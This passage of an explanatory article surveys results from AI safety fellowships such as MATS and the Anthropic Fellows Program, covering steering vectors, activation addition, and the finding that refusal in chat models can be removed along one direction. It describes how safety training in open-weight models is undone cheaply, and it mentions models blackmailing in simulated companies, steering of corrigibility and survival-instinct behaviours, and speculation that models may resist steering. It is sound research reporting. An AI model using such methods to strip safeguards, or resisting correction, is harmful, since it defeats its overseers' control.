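# Influential alignment results that began in AI safety fellowships

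## What are AI safety fellowships, and which influential results began in them?

AI safety fellowships are research programmes in which people, many of them new to the field, spend a few months on one project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most fellowships pay a stipend and aim to produce public work, usually a paper. The two main ones are MATS (originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program), an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the AI company Anthropic runs. Other researchers now cite and build on several findings that people in these two programmes made about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

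### How MATS works

MATS began in late 2021, and 631 researchers had taken part by September 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS used to call participants scholars and now calls them fellows. MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

Applicants to MATS pass through three stages. First, they submit a written application, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. On the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on models, those who advance take one or two standard tests of programming and research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. They then apply to streams and rank them. A stream is a group of fellows who work on one research agenda with the same mentor or team of mentors. Finally, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often add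 interviews or work tests, and rank the applicants they want. MATS makes offers through a matching process that uses both sets of rankings.

Some mentors have added their own selection step. In the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google DeepMind, ran a month-long remote course for his candidates. The course ended in a research sprint, and MATS used the results to help decide whom to accept for the research phase.

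The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and work through obstacles. They traditionally write a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Streams differ in how projects are chosen. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one stream whose mentors assign the direction and another in which mentor and fellow agree on a topic by the second week. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors from several organisations, dozens of researchers pitch projects at a session run by Anthropic. Fellows try the projects out for about a week before stating their preferences.

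After the main phase, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with funding for their research and continued mentorship. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants to its extension. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

MATS has grown a good deal since its best-known papers appeared. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and a different format, with four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. For summer 2026 MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The ratio of fellows to mentors therefore fell from about four to one to nearly one to one, although several mentors may now share a project. Most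 of the MATS results in the table below came from the smaller programme, so they are weaker evidence about the present one.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program and its neighbours

Anthropic announced its programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025. It wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The programme now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. According to Anthropic, its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The stated aim has loosened slightly to a public output "like a paper".

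Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the fellowship's selection process as an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. The stipend totals a little over $65,000 for four months. MATS pays $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week, and also provides housing and food. Anthropic tells applicants that they will primarily use open-source models and public interfaces, which outside researchers can also use.

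Other programmes follow a similar pattern. Pivotal offers nine weeks of full-time, mentored AI safety research in London, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. Astra is a full-time fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs mentors with students and professionals.

### Some terms from machine learning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes new numbers from the previous ones, and the model uses the final numbers to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*, and some are easy to interpret. For example, in a project that MATS lists under summer 2023, Lucia Quirke, Lovis Heindrich and colleagues studied a single neuron whose activation indicates German text.

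Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer every token has a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this the *residual stream*. If *x*ₗ is a token's vector before layer *l*, and *u*ₗ is the output of that layer, then the vector afterwards is

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *u*ₗ

In "the river bank", the vector for "bank" starts out much as it would in "the savings bank". An early layer can add information from the word "river", and later layers can then use the sum. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, a researcher can also add to it or subtract from it and see how the output changes.

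A *direction* is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or a behaviour. To measure how much of the concept is present, they scale the direction to length one and compute its dot product with the activation. For example, if a model had only two numbers per token, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Real models have thousands of numbers per token, but the arithmetic is the same. In another MATS project, Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth and colleagues found a direction for sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. When they removed it, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from a standard sentiment test.

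*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Meta, for example, fine-tuned its Llama 2 models to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and released the result as Llama 2-Chat. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and for a large model this is expensive. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

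*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest case, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. A single rank-1 adapter was enough for Turner, Soligo and colleagues to make a model broadly misaligned.

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* such as Llama 2-Chat, whereas outsiders can use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's services. Some fellows' research depends on this access. Simon Lermen, then a MATS fellow, and two co-authors used LoRA on one graphics processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. The largest model they modified refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets, according to MATS's summary of the paper. Work on directions also needs open weights, because a researcher has to read and alter activations while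 the model runs.

### What it means for a result to begin in a fellowship

A programme can have very different shares in a paper that appears on its website. Three grades of attribution separate the cases:

- *Fellow-led*: fellows led the work during the main phase or the extension.
- *Contributed*: one or more fellows were among the authors, but someone else led.
- *Alumni work*: former fellows did the research after they had left the programme.

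Author order is the most practical way to judge who led a paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. This is only a rough guide, since a second author may have run half the experiments.

The table applies these grades to the headline results, which are fellowship findings that became influential well beyond their own programme. Many concern the internal workings of models. Activation addition and contrastive activation addition change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Representation engineering is a wider family of methods for reading and controlling concepts through activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced the refusal of harmful requests to one direction in the activations of each of 13 chat models. Sparse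 autoencoders break activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

The other results concern behaviour and training. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The sycophancy paper measured how readily AI assistants tell users what they want to hear, and the debate paper tested whether arguments between strong models help a weaker judge find the truth. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait.

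MATS supplies all the citation counts, and the date of each count stands beside it.

| Result | Published | Programme | Fellows among the authors | Mentor or senior author | Citations (date of count) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | August 2023 | MATS | Thiergart, Udell, Mini (3 of 7) | Alex Turner | 475 (17 Aug 2026) | Contributed |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | MATS | Cunningham (1 of 5, first author) | Lee Sharkey | 1,062 (9 Aug 2026) | Fellow-led |
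| Reversal curse | September 2023 | MATS | Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann, Cooper Stickland (4 of 7) | Owain Evans | 461 (17 Aug 2026) | Fellow-led |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | MATS | Goel, Dombrowski (2 of 21) | Dan Hendrycks | 924 (17 Aug 2026) | Contributed |
| Sycophancy | October 2023 | MATS | Tong (1 of 19) | Ethan Perez | 757 (17 Aug 2026) | Contributed |
| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | MATS | Panickssery, Gabrieli, Schulz, Tong (4 of 6) | Evan Hubinger | 671 (17 Aug 2026) | Fellow-led |
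| Debate | February 2024 | MATS | Hughes, Valentine (2 of 10) | Ethan Perez | 244 (17 Aug 2026) | Contributed |
| Refusal direction | June 2024 | MATS | Arditi, Syed (2 of 7) | Neel Nanda | 389 (17 Dec 2025) | Fellow-led |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | MATS | Tan (1 of 8) | Owain Evans | None listed | Contributed |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Cloud, Le (joint first authors) | Owain Evans | None listed | Fellow-led |
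| Persona vectors | July 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Chen, Arditi (first two authors) | Jack Lindsey | None listed | Fellow-led |

Several of these placements are debatable. Turner was both the mentor and the first author on activation addition, so the paper counts here as contributed, but three of his six co-authors were fellows. Tong was only one of 19 authors on the sycophancy paper, but she is listed second. Representation engineering is a clearer case, because two MATS fellows helped write it and MATS can fairly list it, but the paper provides little evidence of what a fellowship can produce by itself.

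The papers in the last two rows are fellow-led work for Anthropic but alumni work for MATS. Andy Arditi led the refusal work as a MATS fellow and then worked on persona vectors at Anthropic. Alex Cloud, one of the two lead authors on subliminal learning, was earlier a fellow in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Sometimes both programmes credit their own fellows with the same project. MATS credits three of its fellows with a study of agentic misalignment, in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic presents that study as the work of its own fellows. Adding up the two programmes' lists would count such work twice.

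Cohort labels can also be unreliable, so the table leaves them out. MATS lists the refusal paper under summer 2024, but the authors' preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, places the work in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24. The winter date is more likely because the paper came out on 17 June 2024, too early for a summer project. Similarly, MATS lists contrastive activation addition under winter 2022–23, but MATS's profile of the first author, Nina Panickssery, puts her in the summer 2023 cohort.

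The eight papers with counts have nearly 5,000 citations between them, roughly a quarter of the just over 19,000 that MATS reports for more than 220 publications. Almost half of the 5,000 are to papers that fellows contributed to but did not lead. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, and the refusal paper's count is eight months older than the others. The table does not include every much-cited MATS paper. Arjun Panickssery's fellow-led study of models that prefer their own writing had 449 citations in August 2026, by MATS's count, 12 fewer than the reversal curse paper.

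## Can a model be steered by adding a vector to its activations?

Adding a vector to a language model's activations can change the topic and tone of its output, and some of its behaviour, without retraining. The effect varies a lot between behaviours and prompts, and a written instruction often works better. Researchers call the added vector a *steering vector* and the wider practice of editing activations *activation engineering*.

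Steering vectors are older than the MATS work on them. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters looked for a vector that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to find the vector *z* that made the sentence most probable:

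*ẑ* = argmax over *z* of Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁, *z*)

Here *x*ₜ is token number *t* of the sentence. The method worked, but every new sentence needed a new search. Alex Turner's stream at MATS later obtained steering vectors by simple subtraction, which it first tried on a maze-solving network.

### From a maze to a language model

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

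In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. In 11 of the layer's 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, the high values followed the location of the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at a key fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

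The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation to a high value, although some parts of the maze were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese's location.

The next experiment led to the language-model work. The researchers recorded the network's activations with the cheese in the maze, recorded them again without it, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. A second vector drew the mouse towards the top-right corner when they added it, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

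MATS supported two of the authors, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. Mini built the maze tools, and Grietzer did much of the statistical analysis. Turner proposed and supervised the project and suggested the cheese vector. The post on the maze work appeared on 11 March 2023 and the post on GPT-2-XL on 13 May, according to his website, The Pond. The maze paper had 22 citations by August 2026, according to MATS, far fewer than the paper that grew out of it.

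### How Activation Addition works

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the same subtraction to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They named the method Activation Addition. It starts from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and has four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
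2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer *l*.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt up to layer *l*, add a multiple of the steering vector to the first few tokens, and let the model continue as usual.

As a formula:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

*h* is the activation for the user's prompt, *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, and *c* sets the strength.

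Suppose the model had two numbers per token instead of 1,600. Just before layer 6, "Love" might give (4, 1) and "Hate" might give (1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, −2), and multiplying by a strength of 5 makes it (15, −10). The user's prompt is "I hate you because", and the activation for "I" is (2, 6). Adding the scaled vector changes it to (17, −4). The other words keep their activations at this point, but later layers pass information between tokens, so the change to "I" can affect what the model writes after "because".

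In the real experiment, the unsteered model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The choice of contrasting prompt matters, since the model still produced insults when Turner and colleagues paired "Love" with a blank prompt instead of "Hate". The vector's strength also matters. At a coefficient of 100, a vector about weddings produced near-nonsense. The published examples make the method look slightly better than it is, because the paper shows the most compelling of three completions for each.

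Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a vector has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt, and found that the vector was more selective. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A wedding vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and hardly changed it on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" at the start of each sentence lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

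### Tests on sentiment and toxic language

The paper also reports standard tests on two other models, OPT and LLaMA-3. In the sentiment test, each model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier judged whether it succeeded.

| Model | Negative to positive: unsteered | Steered | Positive to negative: unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 45% | 56% | 18% | 43% |
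| LLaMA-3 | 42% | 67% | 14% | 27% |

Turner and colleagues claim the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but that claim depends on results from LLaMA-3, a newer model than their competitors used. On OPT, a competing method called PREADD did better than theirs in both directions, with 62% and 63%, although its text was much less fluent.

The gains on toxic language were smaller. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a standard set that tends to draw out offensive text and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. Steering lowered OPT's score from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best competing method reached 0.122. LLaMA-3's score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

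Juan Vazquez, who is not among the fellows MATS credits, ran these tests. Of the three fellows, Lisa Thiergart worked on theory and on where in the prompt to add the vector, David Udell helped write the original post and generated examples, and Mini built infrastructure and tried the method on more models. The fellows therefore contributed more to developing and demonstrating the method than to its benchmark scores.

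### Averaging over many pairs of prompts

A vector from a single pair of prompts also reflects accidental differences between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but each ends with a different answer letter. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answering yes shows corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify the system.

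The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one from the other, and took the mean:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*a*(*p*ᵢ, positive answer) − *a*(*p*ᵢ, negative answer)]

*N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is a question, and *a* gives the activations at one layer. The vector *v* is therefore a difference in means. While the model writes its answer, the method adds a multiple of *v* at every token after the user's prompt.

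The table shows the results for Llama 2 Chat with the vector subtracted, absent and added. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The written-answer figures are GPT-4's average ratings of how much the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, although some averages fall below 1.

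| Behaviour | Choice: subtracted | Choice: none | Choice: added | Written: subtracted | Written: none | Written: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
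| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Most behaviours changed as intended, and corrigibility changed a lot. However, adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, and the refusal vector made almost no difference in written answers. Doubling the normal strength could produce clear changes. At that strength, adding the sycophancy vector led the 7-billion-parameter model to endorse a diet made up entirely of desserts, while subtracting it led the model to advise against the diet. Larger multiples made the writing worse.

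Panickssery and colleagues also combined steering with system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. When the system prompt already asked for the behaviour, adding the vector increased it further for five of the seven behaviours. For three of the seven, steering also shifted written answers further than fine-tuning had, in both directions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not optimise the prompts or the fine-tuning, so these comparisons probably favour steering.

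They describe the loss of general ability as minimal. On a test of general knowledge, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and steering moved this to between 0.57 and 0.65. But each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector, the worst case, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

The fellows on these papers probably came from at least two cohorts. The dates of the maze and GPT-2-XL posts fit the winter 2022–23 cohort, under which MATS lists both papers. Turner and Cloud's page for their MATS stream also places Thiergart and the GPT-2-XL post in that cohort, MATS 3.0. Contrastive Activation Addition fits Panickssery's summer 2023 cohort better, since it used Llama 2, which came out in July 2023. The three other fellows on that paper may have joined in the winter, as the MATS listing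 implies, and continued or returned later.

### Representation engineering

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which shifts activations to make a model's answers more truthful. That October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues) set out a broader programme and applied it to problems including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), calls the approach's two steps "representation reading" and "representation control".

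Linear artificial tomography, one of Zou and colleagues' reading methods, starts from differences between activations, as the MATS methods do. It scales each difference to the same length and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Contrastive Activation Addition takes the plain average of the differences instead. Zou and colleagues also tested averaging, but Panickssery and colleagues used more tightly matched prompts, which differed by a single token, and focused on steering a wider range of behaviours.

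Turner's stream was early, and its method was unusually simple. But several groups reached similar methods within months, so some form of steering by subtraction would probably have appeared in 2023 even without the fellowship.

### Why steering works on some prompts and fails on others

The first papers mostly reported averages, which can hide failures on individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined prompts individually in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions.

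For each question, they measured how far the model's score for the desired answer exceeded its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the *steerability*. If the desired answer leads by 1 point at strength −1 and by 3 points at +1, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that steering pushes the model away from the desired answer.

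Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from irrelevant formatting details. On a corrigibility dataset, for instance, steering worked better when the desired answer was B than when it was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors, but this did not remove the bias.

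They also tested whether vectors made from ordinary prompts still worked when the user's message or the system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new one too, but the average effect was weaker, particularly for Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for safety work, which often aims to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

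Related techniques have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially. The three did not include Activation Addition or its contrastive version, so this is only indirect evidence about the MATS methods.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) partly explains why steering sometimes fails. Each pair of prompts gives its own difference vector, and steering tends to be reliable when these vectors point in similar directions, because their average then represents them well. Steering also works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are clearly separate. Researchers can check both properties before steering, which makes failures easier to anticipate.

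### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

A reliable steering vector would still need some advantage over prompting the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of the two in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated instructions. Most of the methods learned from 144 examples per concept. Another language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

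The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade lowers it sharply. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in existing text, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
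| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |

Difference in means, the calculation behind Contrastive Activation Addition, was among the best methods for detecting a concept but was far worse than prompting at steering towards one. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while difference in means scored about 0.24 on both.

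AxBench favours prompting in one respect. Its concepts came from automatically written labels, which Wu and colleagues say lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Prompting a model to stop being sycophantic may be harder than prompting it to mention a bridge, so AxBench is weaker evidence about the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied.

Turner ran into a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried steering Gemini 1.5 models. They trained their vectors on examples instead of obtaining them by subtraction. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector trained on 256 examples raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 16 percentage points. Putting the same examples into the prompt raised it by 4. The next version of Gemini learned much better from examples in its prompt. Steering then reached 92.6%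 accuracy, but prompting reached 95%, and the project ended.

Turner called the result "largely negative" and said that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical of steering, had predicted it better than Turner himself had. Turner still thinks steering has "targeted applications". His change of view carries some weight because he had more reason than most to want the method to succeed.

Defenders of steering reply that better vectors can close much of the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AxBench, trained vectors with a new method called RePS and describe the results as competitive with prompting. They also report that steering with RePS held up against the kinds of attacks that sometimes let users talk a model out of its written instructions. RePS requires extra training, which the original method did not need.

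*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes a similar case for sparse autoencoders. A better procedure for choosing and labelling directions raised their AxBench score close to LoRA's, a large improvement on the original result. LoRA itself, however, scored well below prompting.

Adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, but a model may arrange a concept along a curve. If the months of the year lay on a circle, for example, a straight path from January to July would cross the middle, where there are no months. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes following the curve instead.

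### Where researchers use steering now

The best-documented uses of steering are in research, mostly on open-weight models. Companies can also steer their own models, but there is little public evidence that they routinely do so in commercial chatbots.

Steering's main scientific value is as a test of cause and effect. A direction may accompany a behaviour without helping to produce it, so seeing the behaviour change when the direction is added is much stronger evidence of a causal role. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of test in their work on refusal, and Anthropic's fellows later steered models during training to prevent unwanted traits.

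Panickssery and colleagues also suggested using steering vectors in safety testing. Harmful behaviour can be hard to trigger with prompts alone, but a steering vector may trigger it directly. If a small vector is enough, the behaviour may also appear in ordinary use.

Tests that use steering could become harder if models learn to recognise it. A commenter in the online forum discussion *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares a steered model to a person on a drug, who can notice the effect and try to resist it. The commenter expects models to resist some steering vectors but not others.

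## Is refusal in chat models controlled by a single direction?

In many chat models, changing the activations along one direction is enough to switch the refusal of harmful requests on or off. Arditi and colleagues found this in Neel Nanda's stream of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. Later studies found other directions that also work, which suggests that refusal is not confined to a single direction inside the model.

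### How the project found its question

Before MATS, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in SPAR, a part-time remote programme. Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky and also led the work on Contrastive Activation Addition, mentored them. Arditi posted the first results in December 2023 as *Refusal mechanisms*.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 32 short requests of the form "Tell me how to make a …". Half were about something harmful, such as a bomb, and half were about something harmless, such as a pie. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a harmful request, copied some of them into a run on a harmless request, and checked whether the model now refused. Copying the activations at one token was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, although its answer was still about pies.

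The researchers traced much of this signal to six attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Copying the output of these heads at double strength also produced refusals. But when they switched the six heads off, the model still refused harmful requests, so it must have had other ways of producing refusals.

At MATS the team kept looking for the refusal circuit, the full set of components that together produce refusal. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview of the paper, they found a rough outline of the circuit but gained little insight from it. They then asked a simpler question, whether many kinds of harmful requests all produce one common feature in the residual stream and whether that feature triggers refusal.

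In a later comment on the preview, Nanda described this as a fallback idea that Arditi came up with from partial results. Nanda already assumed that most concepts correspond to single directions, so he did not expect the paper to matter much. He now counts it among the most influential papers he has supervised.

SPAR deserves part of the credit. Arditi and Obeso ran all the experiments in the preview, apart from some initial tests by Aaquib Syed. MATS lists only Arditi and Syed as fellows.

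### Finding the direction and testing it

The team calculated a difference in means, a method Panickssery had used for other behaviours. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, usually at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This gave one candidate direction per layer. The team tested the candidates on a separate set of harmful requests and kept the one whose removal best suppressed refusal.

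The researchers then ran two tests of whether the chosen direction causes refusal. In the first, they removed the part of the model's activations that lay along the direction. They used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. They checked whether each answer contained a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". They also had a separate model judge whether the answer was safe, because the chat model might drop the apology and still give nothing harmful. Removing the direction suppressed refusal.

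In the second test, the researchers gave the models 128 harmless requests and added the direction at the average strength it has on harmful ones. The models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list five books on machine learning because, it said, this would be unethical. It also warned that gamification can be addictive and should not be used in teaching. The researchers had chosen the direction only for its effect when removed, so this test measured an effect they had not selected for.

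The result held in 13 open-weight models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction had little effect on most standard tests of ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the removal on seven models, and their TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 percentage points.

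The second test was less surprising than the first, because Zou and colleagues had already added a harmfulness direction to one model and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Suppressing refusal in written answers was newer, since Panickssery's refusal vector had barely changed such answers. That result showed how easily people can undo safety training in open-weight models.

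Nanda thinks the paper became widely known largely because this application was so striking. Many readers had not come across the idea that a single direction can represent a concept, and he often meets people who wrongly believe the paper introduced steering vectors.

### What the original claim covered

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that each model has at least one direction whose removal blocks refusal and whose addition causes it. The stronger claim is that refusal has only one dimension, so no other direction would have both effects.

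The two tests support the weaker claim. The preview also made the stronger claim, based on a plot in which harmful and harmless requests separated along a single axis. The plot is less convincing evidence because it shows where the two groups differ most, and smaller differences could still affect whether the model refuses.

The team called it the refusal direction for convenience, but said that it might instead represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation. They did not know how the model computes it from a request or turns it into a refusal, and they were not certain that future models would behave the same way.

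### Other directions that also work

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the stronger claim by searching for directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They counted a direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it stopped refusals without changing the answers to harmless prompts.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from several perpendicular directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and includes every mixture of them with no negative weights:

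*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, where each *λ* ≥ 0 and at least one is above 0

With two starting directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It includes the mixture (0.6, 0.8), which should also control refusal, but excludes (0.6, −0.8) because a negative weight could work against refusal.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 random directions from each cone to test whether those directions controlled refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions became less effective, and they declined faster in smaller models.

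Directions in the same cone might still act through one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other just as strong at every layer.

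They found several directions that met this standard almost exactly and still affected refusal, though each tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed more refusals than removing one, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways.

These results are strong evidence against the one-dimensional account. They are weaker evidence about how models normally refuse, because a search for directions that control refusal can find some that a model rarely uses. Specially optimised text in a prompt could suppress one of the independent directions, so that direction is not purely a product of editing activations, but ordinary prompts may not affect it in the same way.

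The weaker claim, that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, still holds. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed the original kind of direction from four models, and refusal collapsed in all of them. The other directions evidently do not act as backups. Coalson and Hong call such a system "fail-open" because losing one part makes it unsafe.

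### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The original team did not establish what their direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the full prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request.

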